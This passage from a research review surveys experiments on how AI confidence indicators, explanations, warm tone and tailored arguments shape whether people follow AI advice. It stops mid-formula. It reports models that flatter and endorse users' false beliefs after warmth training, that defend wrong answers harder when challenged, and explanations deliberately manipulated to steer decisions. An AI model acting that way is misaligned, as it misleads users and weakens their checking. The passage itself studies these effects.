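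One possible explanation is that shading a few words makes the rest of the answer look verified. The shading is also a poor guide to truth because it showed how likely the model was to produce each word. A word in a true sentence can have a low probability because a synonym was also likely, and a false name can have a high probability.

Scores for each step, by contrast, barely changed agreement, but participants clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere. If so, the uncertainty information replaced the checking it should have encouraged. People who saw these scores were also less confident in their final answers, so greater confidence does not explain why they checked less.

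Besides their level of detail, the three displays differed in appearance and in the methods they used to estimate uncertainty. The researchers defend these extra differences as realistic, but a diagram of the argument could reduce checking even without any scores. The model's estimates were also often too confident, and the result might differ with better estimates.

Developers can also place a confidence label or a list of sources beside the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several of these "factuality indicators" with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about plant care, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others showed sources, or showed high or low confidence as a label, a percentage or a confident or cautious sentence.

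People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those who saw a low-confidence indicator rated it 3.62. The difference in ratings between right and wrong answers was almost exactly the same size (3.77 and 3.62). Both effects were small, but an indicator unrelated to correctness influenced ratings about as much as correctness did.

Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, and correctness mattered far more than any other factor. Warren and colleagues also report that trust fell especially sharply when a confident answer turned out to be wrong, which supports erring on the side of caution. But participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment does not show how indicators affect reliance.

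In interviews, eight chatbot users disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some thought a percentage gave the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One saw no need to check high-confidence answers, assuming the AI had already double-checked them, so even a perfectly calibrated score could mislead that person.

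### How well current models know when they are wrong

The benefit of any of these signals depends on whether a model's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give the probability that each answer was right. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, since a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01.

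Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but smaller Google model, scored 0.367.

The Brier score depends on how often a model is right as well as on its calibration, so a well-calibrated model can still score poorly. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, worse than the random guesser. Flash-Lite's confidence was clearly unreliable, though, because it scored above 0.25, the worst score a perfectly calibrated model can get.

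Newer models also vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. It stated between 90% and 100% confidence for nearly all its answers, which gave users little help in finding the wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated on ordinary questions and slightly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

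A model's estimates of its own chance of success can help predict which problems it will solve, even very hard ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then estimate its chance of success on each. For the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, these estimates predicted success usefully but far from perfectly, with an AUC of 0.714.

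*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged other text, their verdicts matched their stated confidence better than those of earlier models. This consistency doesn't mean the verdicts are correct.

These tests all ask models to report their confidence, usually as a number, but few users ask for this. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer. Most people depend on how the model words its answer when it hasn't been asked how certain it is.

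In 2023, language models seldom hedged unless users prompted them to, and Zhou and colleagues found that 47% of the models' confidently worded answers were wrong. Training may be part of the cause. Developers often train LLMs with a reward model, a program that scores answers based on human raters' preferences. One reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training on scores like these rewards a model for leaving out uncertainty, and people then read its plain answers as confident. Developers can instead train models to word their confidence accurately.

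## Do persuasive explanations improve decisions or only agreement?

A statement of confidence shows people how likely an answer is to be right. Reasons could help more, because people can check them. A doctor who reads that a program flagged a mole as possible melanoma because of its irregular border can look at the mole and reject the diagnosis if the border is smooth. But an LLM can also write fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and the doctor may then accept a diagnosis they would otherwise have doubted.

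The most useful experiments show what people did when the AI was wrong. Few of them strictly test framing, because adding reasons to a recommendation changes the information people receive as well as the wording.

### When people and the AI are equally accurate

In early experiments, people usually decided more accurately when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was also much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. With a gap that large, agreeing with the AI more often is enough to make people more accurate.

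Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were mainly positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Each group with an AI had about 100 people, who saw its answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or sentences that favoured an answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers, sometimes for a wrong answer.

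On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People who also saw highlighting for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

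The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlighting that supported its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the AI's mistakes were easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

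The researchers also tested an AI that argued only for its first choice when it was confident, and for its top two choices when it was not. As they had hoped, people agreed with this AI less often when it was unsure, but their final answers were no more accurate. On the logic questions, 63% of its users found its help useful, compared with 45% of people who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it, although the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Users' ratings would therefore have misled a developer about whether the explanations improved decisions.

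### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

Online workers may not read explanations as carefully as people making real decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with 228 evaluators, of whom 72 were experts and 156 were community volunteers. They screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care, submitted to a competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social enterprises. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should go on to the next round. They worked without an AI, with only a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, or with the same recommendation and written reasons for it. A separate panel of experts also rated the proposals, which gave the researchers a standard for judging the decisions.

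*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in the latest version of the research, evaluators' decisions moved closer to the panel's when the AI gave only a recommendation, but not when it also gave reasons, even though evaluators complied more with the explained recommendations. The reasons had the most influence when the AI recommended rejection, and they led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that the panel wanted to keep.

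Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives figures for these mistakes in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When the AI recommended rejecting a proposal that the experts rated highly, evaluators overrode it 80% of the time when it gave no reasons but only 40% of the time when it did. If four in five of the AI's rejections were correct, the earlier formula for team accuracy implies that reasons would have had to raise acceptance of correct rejections by ten points to offset this 40-point drop. The AI can have wrongly rejected only some of the 48 proposals, so these percentages may depend heavily on a few of them.

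Wrongly rejecting a proposal at this stage can also do more harm than wrongly passing one, because reviewers can still reject a weak proposal in later rounds, but a strong proposal that fails the first round has no second chance. An accuracy measure that counts both mistakes equally would not reflect this difference in harm.

A simple agreement rate can miss the effect of explanations on decisions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's blog post about an experiment, reports that evaluators' decisions matched the AI's roughly 75% of the time whether or not the advice included reasons, compared with 54% when they worked without advice. On these rounded figures, the reasons affected which recommendations evaluators followed more than how many they followed.

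The researchers' conclusions have changed considerably since the first version of their paper in 2024. That version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, focused on how evaluators used the AI, not on whether they chose the right proposals. Evaluators who received AI advice, with or without reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those who received none. When the AI objected on subjective grounds, which depend on personal judgement, evaluators followed its advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. When it objected on objective grounds, which evaluators could check against facts, reasons made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

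*The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of that version, describes the advice with reasons as "particularly effective" because evaluators were more likely to follow it, which treats compliance as success. The 2025 version compared the decisions with the panel's ratings and found that evaluators made better decisions with either kind of AI advice than without AI, but that advice with reasons was no better than recommendations alone. In the latest version, only the recommendations without reasons improve decisions.

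The last two versions may disagree less than they seem to. A small benefit from advice with reasons could be statistically significant in one analysis and not in another. Finding a significant improvement only with bare recommendations also does not show that advice with reasons led to worse decisions than bare recommendations did. The evidence of harm is stronger for wrongly rejected proposals than for decisions overall.

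The explanation for the results has changed as well. In the first version, evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective rejection were more likely to override it, especially when the advice included reasons. The researchers took this as a sign of closer scrutiny. In the latest version, they argue that reasons suppress useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Each explanation could be true of different evaluators. The researchers randomly assigned the type of advice but not the amount of clicking, and evaluators who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more to find grounds for overriding it.

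The right decision about an early-stage idea is also uncertain. A "wrong" rejection in this experiment is one that the expert panel disagreed with, and the panel could have been mistaken about some proposals.

### Neutral and persuasive reasons

The field experiment compared reasons with no reasons, so it can't show whether persuasive wording caused the result. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. In each of 20 cases, its 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and saw an LLM's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. They judged either whether a school student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount.

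A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation, which was neutral for some, somewhat persuasive for others and extremely persuasive for the rest. The explanations were similar in length and difficulty. Participants then chose an answer, rated their confidence in it and learned whether it was right.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance, reduce accuracy and make people's confidence match their accuracy less closely. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). The researchers also found no evidence that the type of explanation affected how well confidence matched accuracy.

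Reliance did change, but not in the expected order. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with somewhat persuasive explanations was not quite significant, and with extremely persuasive ones reliance fell back towards the level for the prediction alone. The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which people may have found unconvincing. The experiment gives some evidence that adding an explanation makes people follow an AI more, but none that persuasive wording increases the effect.

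An exploratory analysis suggests why the extra reliance did not improve accuracy. People who saw only predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. With explanations, people followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

The null result for accuracy rules out a large effect but not a modest benefit or harm. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following its advice five percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, would raise accuracy by only two points. If people answer about 70% of the questions correctly, a rough calculation puts the margin of error for the difference between two of the groups at three points at least.

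Persuasive explanations also looked somewhat worse on other measures. People took longest to decide after reading the extreme ones, even though timing started only once the full text had appeared. About 23% of those who read either kind of persuasive explanation outscored the AI, compared with about 31% of those who read neutral explanations or none, but this difference was not significant.

Participants also learned the right answer after every case, so they could see how often the AI was wrong. A recruiter or a loan officer may wait months to learn whether the AI's advice was right, or never find out. Persuasive wording could have more influence on people who do not get this feedback.

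Text can affect people even if nobody wrote it to persuade them. Some LLMs reason in writing before they answer, mainly because this makes their answers more accurate. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports in its title that showing people this reasoning makes them trust the AI more but displaces knowledge that they have and the AI lacks. If so, an explanation can weaken a team by discouraging people from contributing what only they know.

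### Trust in explanations of wrong answers

People's knowledge also mattered in an experiment on explanations written to defend wrong answers. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed each of 205 people 40 exam-style questions, with an AI's answer and explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based their rating on. The table shows the two most common bases.

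| Basis for the rating | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Share of ratings, right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

When participants relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The difference of 0.06 points was not significant (p = 0.253), but this does not prove that trust was equal. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 points in favour of the wrong answers to 0.16 points in favour of the right ones. This interval allows for only a small difference, but it is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated all the ratings as independent although each person gave 40.

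When participants used their own knowledge, they trusted right answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones. Trust in wrong answers was about the same whether or not they used their own knowledge, and in both cases it was above the middle of the scale. Nearly all the difference came from higher trust in right answers. These averages suggest that knowledge helped people recognise a right answer more than it helped them reject a wrong one. This differs slightly from the interpretation of Fan and colleagues, who describe knowledge as making people less willing to accept misleading explanations.

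Participants also chose the basis for each rating themselves. People who know the answer are likely to say they used their knowledge, and people who don't are likely to rely on the explanation. The near-equal ratings may therefore come largely from questions that people had no other way to judge. The results for difficulty support this, since people trusted wrong answers about one point less on easy questions than on hard ones, and on easy questions trusted wrong answers significantly less than right ones.

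The experiment measured only reported trust, which Spillner and colleagues found to be a weak guide to behaviour. Similar ratings for right and wrong answers therefore do not show that people would have acted on both equally often. The answer and the explanation also changed together, so comparing right and wrong answers does not isolate the effect of framing. To do that, researchers would have to attach different explanations to the same wrong answer and record what people decided.

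Fan and colleagues varied the style of the explanations and found that people generally trusted those resembling sober expert advice more than emotional or flattering ones. This is consistent with Marusich and colleagues' experiment, in which extreme persuasion had a weak effect. When an explanation reads like an advertisement, people can at least tell that someone is trying to convince them.

### The cost of checking

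People may accept a wrong answer with a plausible explanation because they decided that checking it was not worth the effort, not because they are gullible. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of doing the work themselves against those of relying on the AI.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let e be the person's estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check that would reveal and correct the mistake. Checking is worthwhile if

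e·L > c.

If someone thinks the AI is wrong one time in five and a mistake costs $5, checking its advice is worth at most $1 of effort. An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the advice easier to check. But a persuasive explanation may instead lower the person's estimate of how often the AI is wrong, without making the advice easier to check. People will then check less, even if they sensibly weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake.

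In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos describes earlier research in which people worked on a reading task with an AI that summarised a passage and explained its summary. They could check the AI by doing the task themselves or by examining its summary and explanation, which was just as hard. They usually accepted the AI's decision.

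Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to check and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions, which suggests that many earlier studies found no reduction because their explanations did not make the AI's advice much easier to check.

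This could explain several of the results above. Bansal and colleagues' participants had to work through the logic themselves to check an argument about a law-school question, and the evaluators in the field experiment had to go back to the proposal. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' tasks could not have checked the predictions however hard they tried, because facts such as a student's study time and absences don't determine whether the student passes. An explanation could make such a prediction sound more reasonable without helping anyone verify it.

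If this account is right, LLMs should also give people something they can easily check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 people who answered factual questions with an LLM's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the LLM gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. People can check an answer against its sources, and they can see from a contradiction that something is wrong without looking anything up.

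A developer who edits contradictions out of a model's explanations, or trains the model to write more smoothly, could remove a useful warning of errors without making the answers more accurate. The warning only helps people who read with enough attention to notice the contradiction.

Another easy way to check an LLM's answer is to question the LLM about it, but MIT Sloan reports that this backfired in a study of Boston Consulting Group staff. When the consultants challenged an LLM's suggestions for a business case, it generated more forceful defences of its original answer the harder they pushed, even when that answer was wrong. A longer defence gives the consultant no independent evidence, though it may seem like the result of a second check.

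### Explanations that people skip or avoid

If checking an explanation is not worth the effort, people may not read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in an online experiment often spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. Many students in the rental-price experiment never requested an explanation.

Experiments on wording are harder to interpret when an explanation has no effect, because the wording may be unimportant or people may not have read it. Marusich and colleagues tried to get people to read the text by making it appear word by word and showing the answer buttons only at the end. An explanation can also influence people who barely read it. Its length alone may reassure them, as it did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

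People may also avoid an explanation because they would rather not know what is in it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender issuing real $10,000 loans. An AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or not White, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have earned the lender the most money.

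Participants who earned a bonus if the borrower repaid the loan were keen to see the AI's predictions but tended to avoid the explanations. Chan calls this wilful ignorance. Avoiding the explanations let participants follow the profitable recommendation without facing the discrimination behind it. They avoided the explanations less when these were described as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden.

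The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* gives figures from an earlier version of the paper. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, participants whose bonus depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those whose pay did not.

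Whether the explanations improved these decisions depends on the goal. A loan officer who overrides a discriminatory recommendation may treat borrowers more fairly but earn the lender less. The usual count of right and wrong answers does not capture this tradeoff, because a decision can be both profitable and unfair.

In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict over fairness and found that people also undervalue explanations that would help them predict repayment. An AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants first said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

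This information should have made the explanation more valuable. Participants now had good grounds to discount the AI's warning if it had marked the borrower down because of the gap, but not otherwise, and they needed the explanation to tell which was the case. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for it fell by 25.6%. That amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through how the two pieces of information fitted together.

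## Do tone and self-presentation change how far people follow an AI?

People who skip an AI's explanation may still notice its tone. A developer can make an AI chatty or formal, put a doctor's picture beside its answers, or have it apologise for a mistake, without changing the advice. People might then follow the advice more even though it is no better.

### Matching the user's style or circumstances

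An LLM can adapt to users by copying their way of talking or by linking its arguments to their lives. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) separated the effects of the two in an experiment with 240 Americans who had invested in shares. Participants ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers chose regardless of the participant's own ranking. The market data supported several reasonable rankings.

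The AI matched its style to the person's personality for half of the participants, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts, and used a flat tone with the other half. Separately, it tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values for half of the participants. Each tailored reply had to connect a point about the shares to a fact about the person's life, such as their job, income or household. The AI used the same evidence in the same order for everyone, so the tailoring was a form of emphasis framing.

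For each kind of adaptation, the table compares the 120 people who got it with the 120 who did not. Movement is the total number of places the companies shifted towards the AI's ranking.

| Outcome | Style not matched | Style matched | Arguments not tailored | Arguments tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI (maximum 4) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
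| Trust in the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.32 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.41 |

Tailored arguments significantly increased participants' reliance on the AI but not their trust in it. Reliance increased even though participants noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced by the AI (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 without tailoring).

Tailoring did not affect every measure of reliance. When participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company, the company the AI favoured most rose by about 27 points relative to the one it favoured least, with or without tailoring. Tailoring increased the average change in ranking by 0.70 places but movement towards the AI's ranking by only 0.50, so some of the extra changes did not bring participants closer to the AI's advice. The personal details may have led some participants to rethink their own priorities.

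Matching the AI's style had no reliable effect. More people changed their ranking, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, and they ended up no closer to the AI. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 places away from the AI to 0.37 places towards it, so a modest effect is still possible. Participants noticed the matched style much less than the tailored arguments, and a more obvious change of style might have had a larger effect.

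Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found no such advantage for tailoring. Their 407 UK participants read that experts had recommended a budget to cover the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. With either tone, it explained its points to some participants in terms of their job, studies or hobbies.

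The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. An assistant that was only warm or only tailored was about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, while one that was both was about as persuasive as one that was neither. Decisions barely differed between groups. In each, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth nor tailoring significantly affected trust.

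The two experiments may disagree because they tailored the advice to different things. An investor's income and household affect how much risk that person can take, but an analogy from someone's hobby has no bearing on a flood budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such additions may have diluted the arguments. If so, tailoring influences people mainly when it gives them a reason that applies to them, which changes the argument more than its tone.

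### A doctor's picture or an AI icon

Some health apps show a picture of a doctor beside their advice, while others advertise their use of AI. *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues, 2022) tested both approaches in a randomised trial with 494 US adults without professional medical training. Participants read about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes and decided whether he needed professional care or could treat himself. A simulated app then contradicted whatever they had said, and they decided again.

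| Picture in the app | Average trust (1 to 7) | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.50 | 79.4% |
| AI icon | 4.50 | 76.4% |
| Company logo | 4.51 | 77.5% |

Neither picture made a significant difference to trust or reliance, although 97% of participants could recall which one they had seen. For trust, a rough calculation rules out a difference of more than about 0.2 points between the doctor and the logo. The estimate for reliance is less precise, and its confidence interval runs from a decrease in compliance of about eight points with the doctor's picture to an increase of about nine.

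The app was persuasive with any picture. More than half of the people who had been completely certain of their first answer still switched. An expert panel had judged that the man, who had athlete's foot, could treat himself, and 62% of participants agreed at first. The app told these people that he needed professional care, and 77% of them accepted this wrong advice. Among those who had started with the wrong answer, 80% accepted the correction. The published counts imply that the share of right answers fell from 62% to 45%. Participants did not distinguish good advice from bad, although the error did little harm in this case because the man would lose little by seeing a doctor.

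A picture may matter more once people have seen a system make mistakes. Kopka and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which, as reliability declined, people lost trust in a human-like system more slowly than in a plainly technical one. Their own participants judged only one case and had no chance to learn how accurate the app was.

A written introduction to AI also had little effect on trust in an experiment by Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*. They gave 280 Italians a history of AI, a technical account of its abilities or a recipe for tiramisu, then asked them to rate several imaginary AI systems. Trust was not significantly higher after either text about AI than after the recipe. The system's purpose mattered more, and people trusted AI less with personal relationships than with insurance or medicine.

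### Showing people an AI's values

Self-presentation can also make people rely less on an AI. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food, while an LLM suggested how to continue. They measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI.

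Before writing, some participants saw a bar chart of values attributed to the AI, such as the importance of family, work and religion in its "life". The researchers had produced the chart by giving the model 15 questions from an international values survey. They tested three versions:

- One group saw the chart before writing and answered the values questions about themselves only afterwards.
- Another group answered the questions first and then saw the chart.
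- A third group answered the questions first and then saw their own answers beside the AI's.

Only the simplest version, in which people saw the chart without first considering their own values, significantly reduced reliance. The AI supplied 24% of this group's text, compared with 36% in the group that saw no chart. The other two versions averaged about 32%, judging from the published figures. Gao and colleagues had expected the direct comparison to work best.

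However, the evidence for the simple version is weaker than it looks. The group without a chart had also answered the values questions before writing, so it differed from the successful group in two ways. A fairer comparison uses people who answered the questions first and then saw the same chart, and their reliance was not significantly lower. The analysis also treated each person's two texts as independent. If people's use of the AI was even moderately similar across their two texts, the result would miss the researchers' significance threshold.

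The chart may have worked as a general warning. Most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with the values it showed, so the chart could not help people decide which ones to reject. Lower reliance may still have been useful, because AI suggestions tend to make people's writing more alike. Texts from the group with the simple chart resembled one another less than those from the group without one.

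### Explaining disobedience, lies and mistakes

People may want an AI teammate to explain its behaviour as well as its advice. In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) gave 156 people scenarios in which a human or AI teammate explained something it had done. Explanations increased trust in the AI when it had disobeyed a human's order, but reduced trust when it had lied.

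A good explanation for disobedience can show that the order was a mistake. An explanation for a lie comes from a teammate that has just proved unreliable, and it may also confirm that the deception was deliberate. This could account for the difference, though the experiment measured people's opinions of the teammate, not whether they would follow its advice.

After an ordinary mistake, the AI can also apologise or deny responsibility. Much of the evidence comes from studies of robots. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives typical wordings for a robot that has taken a package to the wrong room. The robot could explain the mistake ("I mixed up the room numbers"), apologise and promise not to repeat it, or insist "I didn't make a mistake" and blame the information it was given.

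According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies that accept blame can restore more trust than denials, and a denial can be worse than saying nothing. An explanation may strengthen the apology. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes combining the two as among the most effective ways to repair trust in a robot.

But accepting blame does not always restore the most trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot regained the most trust by attributing its failure to outside causes, and the least by attributing it to a lack of integrity. The kind of machine may explain some of the conflicting findings. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) describes research by Kim and Song in which human-like agents restored trust better by blaming themselves, and machine-like agents by blaming their surroundings.

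Apologies, explanations and promises also become less effective when the errors continue, and a broken promise lowers trust more than a simpler attempt to repair trust would have. It is sensible for users to react this way. A true explanation that someone has cleaned the robot's smudged camera gives people a reason to expect fewer mistakes, which an apology alone does not. Trust should recover only if the fault has been fixed, but researchers usually count a trust repair as successful if trust recovers.

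### Warm and flattering wording

Developers often give chatbots a friendly manner. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether this makes people accept wrong answers. In the study, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. A chatbot's answer appeared beside every question and was wrong half the time. Some participants saw a neutral chatbot, while others saw one that gave the same answers with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web.

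The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030), and the researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large (p = 0.057), which suggests that warmth made people more likely to agree in general. The style had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people checked other sources.

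Even the effect on wrong answers is uncertain. The analysis adjusted for participants' confidence and for how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot, but participants gave these ratings after answering. Warmth could have changed the ratings too, and adjusting for them would then distort the estimate.

The researchers in that experiment changed only the style and kept the facts the same, but training a model to be warmer may also change what it says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to give warmer replies and compared each with its original. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes have real consequences. The increase was largest when users expressed vulnerability.

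Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report in a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute that the warm models were also about 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. For example, most models confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but the researchers' web page of the same title shows a warmer model calling it "an interesting response". One plausible reason is that correcting someone can seem unfriendly.

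A warm model could cause harm both by making more mistakes and by making people more willing to accept them. If an AI is right 80% of the time and people accept half of its wrong answers, they accept a wrong answer in 10% of cases. If warmth lowered the AI's accuracy to 70% and raised acceptance of wrong answers to 60%, that share would rise to 18%. None of the experiments discussed here measured both effects in the same system.

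Flattery may be most effective when it supports what the user already thinks. Rahman and colleagues describe research by Cheng and colleagues in which people trusted and preferred an AI that affirmed their views, though it also made them surer that they were right and led to less constructive intentions. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, flattering explanations earned less trust than sober ones, but they defended the AI's answer rather than an opinion the user already held.

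The usual measures of reliance, such as how often people switch to the AI's answer, can miss the influence of praise. If an AI praises someone's mistaken view, that person has no reason to switch, so the switch rate stays at zero. To detect the influence, researchers would need to measure whether the person became more confident or stopped looking for other opinions.

There is only weak evidence that tone changes people's decisions when the advice stays the same. Unlike a friendly greeting, "I'm not sure" gives people information about the answer, so it can change what they decide. Tone matters more when it makes an AI agree with a user's mistakes, or when training an AI to use a certain tone makes its answers less accurate. It may also matter more over time, because someone who consults the same friendly assistant every day may grow attached to it and question it less. The experiments on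 matched style, doctors' pictures and warm wording each took place in a single session, so they did not test this.

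## Can an AI learn which explanation will move a person?

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote several versions of a message and measured which had the most effect. A developer with records of people's past decisions could automate this by training a program to predict how people respond to explanations, then searching for the explanation most likely to produce the decision the developer wants. Something similar can happen without anyone planning it, because developers often train LLMs to give answers that people approve of.

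### Searching for the explanation that works

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested deliberately manipulated explanations on four tasks with two possible answers each. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. An AI recommended an answer for each case and was right 62% of the time on reoffending and 76% to 86% of the time on the other tasks.

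The explanations were scores rather than sentences. Each score showed how far one feature of the case, such as a person's level of education, pushed the AI towards one answer or the other. LIME and SHAP, two standard methods, estimate such scores by analysing the AI.

To learn how people respond, Li and Yin had 272 participants make 15 decisions each. Some saw ordinary LIME or SHAP scores, and others saw versions in which the researchers had randomly hidden or exaggerated some of the scores. Let x be the features of a case, m the AI's recommendation, e the list of scores and d the person's decision. A small neural network with adjustable weights w estimates

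P_w(d | x, m, e),

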